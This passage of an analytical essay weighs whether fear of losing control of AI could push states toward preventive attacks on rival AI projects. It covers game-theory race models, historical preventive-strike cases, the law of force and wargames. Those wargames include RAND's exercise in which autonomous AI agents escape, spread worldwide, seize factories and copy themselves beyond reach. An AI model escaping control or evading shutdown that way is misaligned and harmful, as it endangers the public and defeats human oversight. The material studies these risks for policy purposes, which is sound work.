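A leading state could try to lower *k* by promising not to use its AI to endanger anyone's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They call using AI in this way "trampling" and argue that renouncing it would be in America's interest, because a war with a near-equal power would do great harm even to the winner.

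The obvious way to make the promise credible is to announce it publicly, so that voters and other governments would punish a president who broke it. Patell and Guest doubt the punishment would be severe enough. American voters might not mind their government breaking its word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Governments normally hold one another to account because they will have to deal with one another again, but a state with overwhelming power would need the others' goodwill less. An aggressive government could make the promise and then break it once it had the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

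The people making the promise may also change. A president who sincerely wants to leave China alone could be replaced by one who does not, or could come to want dominance once it was available. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, where "type" is the game theory term for what a player is really like. An adversary has few ways to find out how American officials would behave with more power than anyone has ever held.

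Even so, Patell and Guest think a promise could help if partial belief were enough. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to trample them if it did. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only needs to hold for a few years. A modest gain in confidence could then be enough to keep them from attacking. The United States could also try to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Or it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide its models' behavior.

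With the invented numbers, this strategy works only when *r* is low. When *r* is 0.05, lowering *k* from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the left side from 45.25 to 7.25, and the promise prevents the attack. When *r* is 0.5, the same promise reduces it only from 47.5 to 27.5, which is still high enough to make attacking worthwhile. Once *r* exceeds 0.4, even a perfectly believed promise is not enough, because the neighbor's fear that the builder will lose control is enough reason to attack on its own.

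Fear of an accident can also make the promise less credible. A rule about sovereignty in a model's specifications will reassure a foreign government only if that government believes the model will obey it. If scientists have convinced the government that nobody can make such models obey, it has no reason to trust this one to obey.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint alone would run into the same limit. Resilience might lower *s*, but it would not lower *r*. To lower *r*, the builder would have to show outsiders that it can control its system, or slow down until it can.

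### Nuclear retaliation

With *L* at 100 and *s* at 0.5, the left side of the formula is at most 50. If the threat of nuclear retaliation raises *C* above 50, attacking is not worthwhile, however frightened the state is. This may be the main reason Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is plausible for the United States and China.

Much then depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would. AI might help a state find an enemy's submarines or shoot down its missiles, but Fearon thinks the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, attack becomes less attractive. *C* stays high, and *k* is lower because a country with nuclear weapons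 is difficult to dominate.

But leaders would have to believe this, and a state that feared for its deterrent might act before finding out. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives and suggests that faster development could improve stability by bringing clarity sooner. Faster development would shorten the period in which leaders can misjudge the balance of power, but it would also leave less time to learn how to control the system.

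Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state could also persuade itself that a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a tactical nuclear weapon would lead only to a limited war, because its victim would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. In the formula, *C* would then be the cost of nuclear war multiplied by a probability that the attacker considers small. Attackers have often been wrong about how limited their wars would be, and this one would be guessing how an enemy it had just attacked would respond.

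### Haste after a failed attack

The formula also leaves out what happens if an attack fails. Engineers who have lost several months of work may try to make up the time by testing less, and a government that expects another attack may want to finish before it comes. A commentator writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects rivalry alone to have a similar effect, with states launching unfinished and unsafe systems to keep a rival from deploying first.

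Suppose that a failed attack on the trusted rival raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.7. The total chance of disaster, counting both escape and domination, rises from 0.55 to 0.73. Since the attack fails half the time, the added expected loss is

0.5 × 100 × (0.73 − 0.55) = 9

Subtracting this from 27.5 leaves 18.5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. With the feared rival, the same haste adds an expected loss of only 1, which is too small to change the decision. A state that sincerely worries about loss of control should therefore be much more hesitant to use sabotage that might fail than a state that worries about domination.

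Sabotage might also have the opposite effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks, or even the threat of them, can keep leading developers from rushing ahead and make a large lead harder to obtain. A project that doesn't expect to get far ahead may have less reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure which methods of attack states would be willing to use, and whether better security would defeat them. The outcome probably depends on whether the developer thinks it can finish before its enemies attack again.

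### Whether a warning can persuade the builder

The warning was safe in the worked example because *b* fell from 1 to 0.3, but that fall is not guaranteed. A builder may accept that its AI could escape, yet keep building because it expects its rival to do the same. Several game theorists have tried to work out when a builder would stop.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between normal development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risks. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and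 great-power war.

If the other country is being careful, acceleration pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the expected gain from having a better chance of coming first. When it is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. When *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where neither wants to accelerate if the other is careful. If *A* were 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3, the gain would be 16, so a warning that raised the expected cost from 10 to 20 would move them from the prisoner's dilemma to the coordination game.

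That would make an agreement possible but not certain. In this model, *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear *c* anyway, so it may as well accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need a shared view of the risk, knowledge that they share it, and ways to check each other's behavior. A secret briefing that terrified the president would not be enough, because the Chinese government would not know about it. Public warnings have an advantage because each government can see that the other has heard them.

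In a longer version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development is more profitable in the meantime and AGI is probably a long way off. Warnings that the danger is only months away could therefore make cooperation harder to sustain if leaders believed the timing but still thought the prize was greater than the risk, because they would expect fewer years of peaceful profit.

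Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is disastrous if two assumptions used to justify the race are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped, and it would probably have to improve so quickly that controlling it would be very difficult. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow democracy at home.

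They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. Their example uses the following payoffs for each country:

| What this country does | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Because a country needs so little confidence in its rival, Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work. They have less faith in promises, since no realistic penalty for breaking one could outweigh a threat to a state's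 survival.

The result depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were only 3, the required confidence would rise to 50 percent. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence would not accept these payoffs, and another example in the same paper shows why. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China controls it, so it builds. A warning could reverse this decision by raising the American estimate of its own risk of losing control from 10 percent to more than 20, or by making China so cautious that its chance of building falls below 10 percent.

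Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine the two possibilities in one model. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance that its system causes a catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and removes the risk. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For evenly matched states, with everything at stake and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

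- if the cost is below about 1.6, both states race;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause;
- above about 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

If losing the race safely is less bad, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Promises of restraint would make a rival less eager to attack, and might therefore also make it less afraid to stop building.

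Roussel and colleagues think states are moving toward the point where a pause would suit them. They cite statements by scientists, the creation of government safety institutes, and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Their evidence shows that alarm has spread, but the people who decide whether to build may not share it. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. The Lowy Institute commentator argues that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first. If so, more warnings may not reduce *b* much.

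Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues let their players attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage and finds a worse outcome. The United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in the simplest version of the game each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misaligned AI. In this model, a believable warning about loss of control is one of the few things that could stop the two countries from sabotaging each other.

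Attack may be most tempting when a warning convinces only the leading state. Roussel and colleagues find that a state with a clear lead may pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. In their model, the leader cannot act against its rival. A real government that had paused its own program for safety and saw a less careful rival catching up would sincerely fear loss of control, have a lead to protect, and probably have the means to attack.

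## What past threat claims and the law of force show about justifying preventive attack

A government that wanted to attack a rival's AI project would have to justify the attack to whoever must approve it at home, and afterwards to other states. No government has yet tried to justify an attack by citing the risk of runaway AI, but several have made similar arguments about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

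### Iraq in 2003

In September 2002 Blair's government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could use some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons voted by 412 to 149 to use "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq, and the invasion began two days later.

*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe, 2008) divides securitization into two stages, using Britain's decision to invade Iraq as its case. In the identification stage, an audience agrees that something is a security threat, and in the mobilization stage, an audience agrees to extraordinary means of dealing with it. The public's moral support helps at the first stage, but the formal support that Blair won from Parliament matters more.

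People can therefore accept a threat claim and still reject the war. Shortly before the decisive vote, 217 members of Parliament supported an amendment saying that the case for war had not yet been established. Many of them believed that Iraq had banned weapons but wanted to give the UN inspectors more time. A legislature could likewise agree that a foreign AI laboratory was dangerous and vote against bombing it. But Blair could legally have gone to war without the vote, as any British prime minister can.

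*To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024) compares Blair with the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, whose support the George W. Bush administration also wanted. Blair presented Iraq as a threat and joined the war, while Schröder did neither, and the paper attributes each country's decision to its leader's own choices. This may overstate the effect of Blair's speeches. In July 2002, two months before the dossier, he had written to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." If he had already made up his mind, the threat claim helped him get permission for the war but did not make him want it.

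A threat claim can also constrain the leader who makes it. E-International Relations' *Review* of a book on securitization and the Iraq War notes that leaders who justify an invasion by saying democracies are peaceful must then behave as they say democracies do. Blair had based his case for the war on Iraq's weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In 2013, after a debate full of references to Iraq, the Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action over Syria's chemical weapons. If a government bombed a laboratory and could not show that the laboratory's AI had been close to escaping, legislators might reject the next warning even if it was true.

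### Thirty years of warnings about Iran

Israeli leaders persuaded their public in the 1990s that Iran's nuclear program threatened Israel's existence. In *Securitization climax*, Lupovici (2016) describes how the alarm reached a new peak under Benjamin Netanyahu between 2009 and 2013, especially in 2012. Lupovici argues that leaders stage such a climax to justify harsher measures than they have already taken.

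However, Israel did not bomb Iran in 2012. It continued its campaign of sabotage and assassination, but the US government and several former Israeli security chiefs opposed an air strike. Israel launched the strikes in June 2025, after badly damaging Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. By then the threat claim was about thirty years old, so it cannot explain the timing. It probably did make most Israelis ready to accept an attack when the military opportunity came.

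The same claim had also helped diplomacy. In *When securitisation fails and succeeds at the same time*, Dieudonné (2024) studies the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. American supporters of the agreement called it a peace initiative and opponents called it a historic blunder, but both sides relied on the same account of the Iranian threat.

After Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, its representative told the Security Council that Israel had acted in self-defence. According to the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, he cited uranium enriched to a level with no civilian use, obstruction of inspectors and work on warhead designs. Four days later Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In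 a letter dated 27 June, the United States Mission to the United Nations (2025) called the bombing collective self-defence, meaning helping an ally defend itself, and also mentioned a vital American interest in ending Iran's nuclear program.

The two countries began a much larger war on 28 February 2026. *At the UN the attack on Iran* (Meletis, 2026) reports that they told the Council that Iran's policies threatened Israel's existence. The American ambassador, Waltz (2026), added that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith, which made force look like a last resort. His letter also presented the operations as part of a conflict already under way. The State Department repeated this claim in April, calling the war "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026). If the conflict had never stopped,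 the United States would not need to show that Iran was about to attack, but Völkerrechtsblog finds this argument unconvincing.

Other governments mostly reacted to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 according to their existing loyalties. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but did not call its attack lawful, and Australia supported the American strikes. China, Russia and about twenty Arab and Muslim-majority countries condemned Israel. But Israel's friends had become more tolerant since 1981, when the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

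Lawyers were harder to persuade, but their objections did not stop the 2025 strikes or the 2026 war. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the strikes were illegal because Iran had not committed an armed attack. Just Security, an American site on law and national security, describes a broad consensus that the war exceeded the right of self-defence. It mentions that even Michael Schmitt, who had been open to defending Israel's 2025 operation, did not defend the 2026 war.

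### The attack on China that Washington rejected

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how the United States considered, but never carried out, a preventive attack on China's nuclear program. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought that a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". He mused about sending an anonymous plane to destroy China's nuclear facilities. The CIA considered dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams, and in December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for conventional air strikes. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

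For most of this time nobody had carefully examined what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in 1963 and concluded that a bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could still destroy China and Chinese leaders were cautious. In April 1964 he studied four ways to attack, including American bombing and a Taiwanese commando raid. Success might have discouraged India and Japan from building their own bombs. But the attackers might miss unknown sites, China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. An unprovoked attack would also damage America's reputation.

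McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought a summary of Robert Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". Even so, on 15 September 1964 he and other senior officials decided they would rather let China test its bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. President Lyndon Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later, Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but the ambassador already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

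It is unclear how much Robert Johnson's work influenced the president. Burr and Richelson also mention the coming election, the Soviet refusal to help and the president's fear of a wider war as American involvement in Vietnam grew. But Robert Johnson had given officials a well-argued, less alarming view of the threat, and at least one White House aide thought that it removed much of the reason to attack.

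He could argue this because he considered a Chinese bomb tolerable, which nobody could say about an AI that might kill everyone. His confidence also rested on deterrence, which may restrain a government but cannot prevent an accident. His practical objections apply more easily to AI, since an attacker could miss a hidden data center or gain only a short delay. When another official suggested that the secretary of state hint publicly at preventive action, Johnson warned that this would help China prepare, spread fear of war and give China a justification for its bomb. Public threats under MAIM could have similar effects.

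### Ebola, climate change and the absence of an enemy

In September 2014 the Security Council unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, in a resolution sponsored by more than 130 countries. The United Nations created its first emergency health mission, and the United States sent about 3,000 soldiers to Liberia to build treatment centers and move supplies. Governments accepted the threat claim and took extraordinary measures without anyone proposing an attack on Liberia.

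Climate change has been less successfully securitized. The Council first debated it in 2007, and in 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate-related risks a regular part of the Council's work. Low-lying island states face a near-existential threat, but no state has used force to stop another's emissions.

Two differences may help explain why Iraq and Iran were attacked while Ebola did not lead to an attack. Bush and Blair could blame Saddam Hussein, and Israel could blame Iran's leaders, whereas nobody was spreading Ebola on purpose. Bombs are also more useful against a nuclear plant than against a virus. An enemy alone is not enough to lead to an attack, since Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had one in China and did not attack. We cannot tell from these few cases which difference matters more.

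Loss of control resembles Ebola in that nobody intends the harm. But an AI that might escape would probably come from a few expensive buildings in a known country, and bombs could destroy them. The Liberian government also wanted foreign help, while a state that valued its AI project would probably refuse it. Once a speaker names who is building the AI, loss of control looks much more like Iran's nuclear program.

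### Self-defence and imminence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other, with two exceptions. In an analysis of the war on Iran, Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Security Council may authorize force under Article 42, and that Article 51 preserves the right to necessary and proportionate self-defence in response to an armed attack. States must report any use of this right to the Council, which is why Washington sent letters about Iran.

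Many lawyers believe a state may also use force just before it is attacked. They often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

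Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 tried to relax this test. It argued that terrorists and hostile states could strike without visible preparation, so the United States would act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategy called this pre-emption, although it also covered preventive attack. Even Britain did not adopt it. Lord Goldsmith, Blair's attorney general, advised in March 2003 that international law recognized no right to use force against a danger that was not imminent. Blair had stressed the threat in his speeches, but Britain's legal case relied on Security Council resolutions dating back to 1990.

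The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that preventive self-defence, though legally contested, is at least an attempt to stay within the law, and accuses the Trump administration of no longer even pretending to try. The accusation goes too far, because the administration tried to find a legal basis, however weak, in its letters to the Security Council, which included the claim that a conflict was already ongoing.

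Suppose a private company abroad is training an AI in a civilian data center, and another government believes the system will escape within a month. Neither the company nor its government is preparing an armed attack, so a strike would not qualify as self-defense under Article 51 or the *Caroline* test. Even the 2002 strategy would be a poor fit, because it concerned an enemy that might attack at an unknown time. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen similarly consider China's AI development extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

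Scher and colleagues nevertheless cite Article 51 in their draft treaty, saying that the speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". Their precedents include UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 air strikes and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that states have acted against dangerous technology, but not that the law allows any state to do so alone. The Security Council authorized the sanctions, while many lawyers consider the 2025 strikes illegal. Treaty members would also promise not to treat properly conducted attacks as aggression, which could arguably count as advance consent. But the draft permits attacks on states that have withdrawn or never joined, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries outside it.

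The law might treat a system differently once it had escaped and begun to damage other countries. Lawyers would then have to decide whether unintended damage can be an armed attack. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines the related question of whether a state must intend to use force to violate Article 2(4).

A victim might also invoke the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force against attackers in a country that will not or cannot stop them. Terranova (2023) considers how AI affects this doctrine and suggests removing the "unable" part. That would protect a government that had tried and failed to shut down a runaway system. By then, bombing the original data center might achieve nothing, because the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

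The Security Council could authorize force even if no armed attack had occurred, because it only needs to find a threat to peace, as it found the Ebola outbreak to be. But the United States and China are the countries most likely to build an AI system that escapes human control, and each could veto a resolution authorizing an attack on it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes using human rights law to bring cases about AI before international tribunals, as climate campaigners have done. This peaceful route would not require a tribunal to identify an enemy, but it would probably be far too slow to stop a training run that ends next month.

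### When sabotage counts as force

Many lawyers say that a cyberattack counts as force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide by legal experts, lists several factors for judging this. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) emphasizes one of them, how directly the operation caused the damage. Malware that started a fire by making a data center's cooling system fail would probably qualify, but corrupted training data that made a model less capable probably would not.

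Corn and Jensen think the great majority of cyber operations fall below the threshold for a use of force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but no state had made that claim when Corn and Jensen wrote. Below the threshold, a state must still respect the rule against intervention, which prohibits coercing another state on matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think carefully designed sabotage of AI data could avoid breaking this rule, and they find no rule against cyber sabotage as such.

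This is a permissive interpretation. France and several other European countries hold that a damaging cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty even without coercion. Sabotage under MAIM would also be more likely than an isolated, secret operation to count as coercion, because it is meant to make a rival give up a project it has chosen to pursue.

### The plea of necessity

International law also recognises a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. It fits loss of control better than self-defence does because it covers emergencies that nobody intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out strict conditions for the plea in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international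 community. A state that helped to cause the peril cannot use the plea.

The closest precedent is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. The Liberian-flagged oil tanker had run aground outside British territorial waters and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. The bombing shows that states may tolerate the destruction of foreign property to stop an accident. But nobody was on board and the owners had little left to lose, whereas a working data center would have staff inside and a government determined to keep it.

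A scientist's warning could also be too uncertain to satisfy the test. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's claim that the risk of environmental damage justified abandoning a dam project. The court said that a distant peril can count as "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary had not shown this. A 10 percent chance of extinction would not meet that standard, although it would be a strong reason to regulate AI. The United States or China would have a further problem if it was racing to build the same technology, because it would arguably have helped create the danger.

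Even if the danger were certain, the plea of necessity would probably not excuse an air strike. Necessity cannot justify breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, and the ban on aggression is a standard example. At most, the plea might excuse limited sabotage that falls short of force, if inspections, diplomacy and everything else had failed.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Most of the cases in which states considered preventive attack concern nuclear weapons, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works, finds that researchers repeatedly mention the same differences: AI is largely software, private companies lead its development, outsiders have trouble monitoring it, and there is no consensus about its dangers like the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

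These differences mostly weaken the case for an attack. A destroyed enrichment plant may take years to replace, but engineers can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a data center that trains a dangerous model may look like one that serves banks and hospitals. Bombing one that serves them would harm customers and patients. Iran had also signed a treaty promising not to build nuclear weapons, so its accusers could point to a rule and a history of inspections. No such treaty exists for superintelligence. Robert Johnson similarly wrote in 1964 that the world might accept action against China if it were openly violating a worldwide arms control agreement.

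A nuclear bomb is normally used only when somebody orders it, so its owner's enemies can try to deter that order. If an AI system can act without orders, threatening its owner may not help, which could make an attack more attractive.

The historical examples are also less encouraging than they look. Barnett and Scher cite the sabotage of nuclear weapons programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents for sabotaging AI, but the Allies were already at war with Germany, and North Korea has nuclear weapons today.

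*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that such comparisons can still be useful as warnings. The Chinese case is a good example. American analysts had satellite photographs of China's nuclear sites, but they expected a plutonium bomb, and as late as August 1964 they expected no test until the following year. China's bomb used uranium from the Lanzhou plant, which Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. If commandos had destroyed only the suspected reactor at Baotou, the Lanzhou plant would have survived.

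## How officials respond when an AI seems out of control

American officials had years to study China's nuclear program before they decided not to attack it. In a crisis over AI, they might have only days, and they might not know whether they were facing an attack or an accident. No government has yet faced such a decision, so most evidence about how officials would behave comes from exercises.

### An attack that nobody can trace

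RAND designed one of these exercises around a runaway AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and asked the group to recommend a response. The exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation.

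In the first turn, players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

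What players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected culprit | Response players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks fast enough to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

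Players thought the United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan and ask Beijing for close cooperation against a rogue AI in the same week. In every run, some players therefore wanted the government to invest in ways to trace AI attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defenses for military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

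The players said that if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Much of the preventive action they discussed was domestic, such as disconnecting vulnerable infrastructure.

Once players knew that an AI was responsible, all four groups said cooperation with China would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. But they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Even after facing a runaway AI, at least some players in every run wanted to develop more AI for cyber defence.

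All four groups also wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. The agents had spread around the world, and an electromagnetic pulse over a Chinese data center would be an attack on China even if the AI was the target.

### Mistaking an escape for an attack

Suppose that AI agents escape from an American laboratory, Washington blames China, and American forces move toward Taiwan. Chinese leaders, whose own networks are also failing, could reasonably conclude that the United States caused the failures and is about to launch an invasion or a blockade. The two governments would stop sharing information just when they needed it to contain the agents. American leaders who had publicly accused China would also find it hard to admit they were wrong.

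The opposite mistake could also do harm. If China launched a cyberattack before moving against Taiwan and American officials mistook it for a rogue AI, they might tell Beijing which American networks were failing. They might also shut down ports and railways, causing disruption the attacker wanted.

Even a short delay can matter. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a game CSIS ran in July 2026 with members of two House committees. The members played the United States in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In its first move, the AI agent concentrated on West Coast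 ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. The aim was to buy time while Washington worked out what was happening and tried to send troops and supplies.

An attacker in this position would have a strong incentive to claim that its AI had escaped. A government whose AI really had escaped might therefore not be believed, and might prefer to say nothing.

Warnings about loss of control could help prevent the first mistake. Officials who had never heard that an AI might act on its own would probably consider only human culprits, with China near the top of the list. The warnings give them another explanation to check, one that calls for working with China. This is probably the best evidence from the exercises that such warnings can make war less likely.

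That benefit could disappear if officials traced the AI to a Chinese company. Some players wanted to know who had built or owned the agents so that they could rally other countries against a dangerous attacker. RAND gave the agents no nationality, so the exercise cannot show whether players would still have wanted to cooperate with the country that released them. The exercise also began after the disaster, while a preventive attack would target a project that had not yet harmed anyone.

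By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run all 11 players had government experience, and in another only one of the 12 did. Smith and colleagues describe the discussions but don't report how many players favored each option. Players also faced no real consequences for being wrong, and in the second turn RAND told them for certain that an AI was responsible, whereas real officials would probably receive conflicting assessments. The exercise is useful for identifying considerations that officials might raise, but not for estimating how likely they would be to choose war.

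### Deciding whether there is a crisis

European officials had trouble with an earlier question in exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 people played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and whose weights anyone could download.

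Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem that had grown. They could not test the model independently, so they had to rely on its developer's assessment of the risk. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The scenario concerned misuse, but a government whose favored company had lost control of a model would have the same reasons to hesitate, and foreign governments might see the delay as a cover-up.

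The Europeans wanted to agree in advance on thresholds for when an incident becomes a crisis. Thresholds would save time, but they could also commit a government to a strong response before it knew what had happened.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, people play political leaders and company executives as AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that thought they were losing sometimes used military action to stop whoever was ahead from "deploying radically transformative AI". Their motive looks like the fear of domination in MAIM. The game's developers also found that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, which would give a rival some reason to doubt a laboratory's assurances.

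### What the public might support

No known large, representative survey has measured support for an attack on a foreign AI project. The closest evidence comes from very small experiments posted on the online forum LessWrong.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a study of 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram. About half of them first imagined being the US president. In the scenario, a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China will soon give it control of many systems, including military ones. Advisers call this a plausible existential threat to national security and unanimously recommend an immediate strike with everything available. Thirty-eight percent of this group, probably about eight people, authorized the strike.

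All participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates, such as 19 percent instead of 13 percent for a robust joint pause in AI development. The combined result was statistically significant (p = 0.040). But the participants were predicting what would happen, not saying what they wanted.

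*Mikko's Shortform* reports two similar experiments with 39 and 40 people in the United States. In the one with a strike scenario, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized the attack, though each percentage may describe only ten or twenty people. The scenario did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation, which both groups already supported strongly. Agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. A commenter pointed out that people would probably say the same about sole control of anything.

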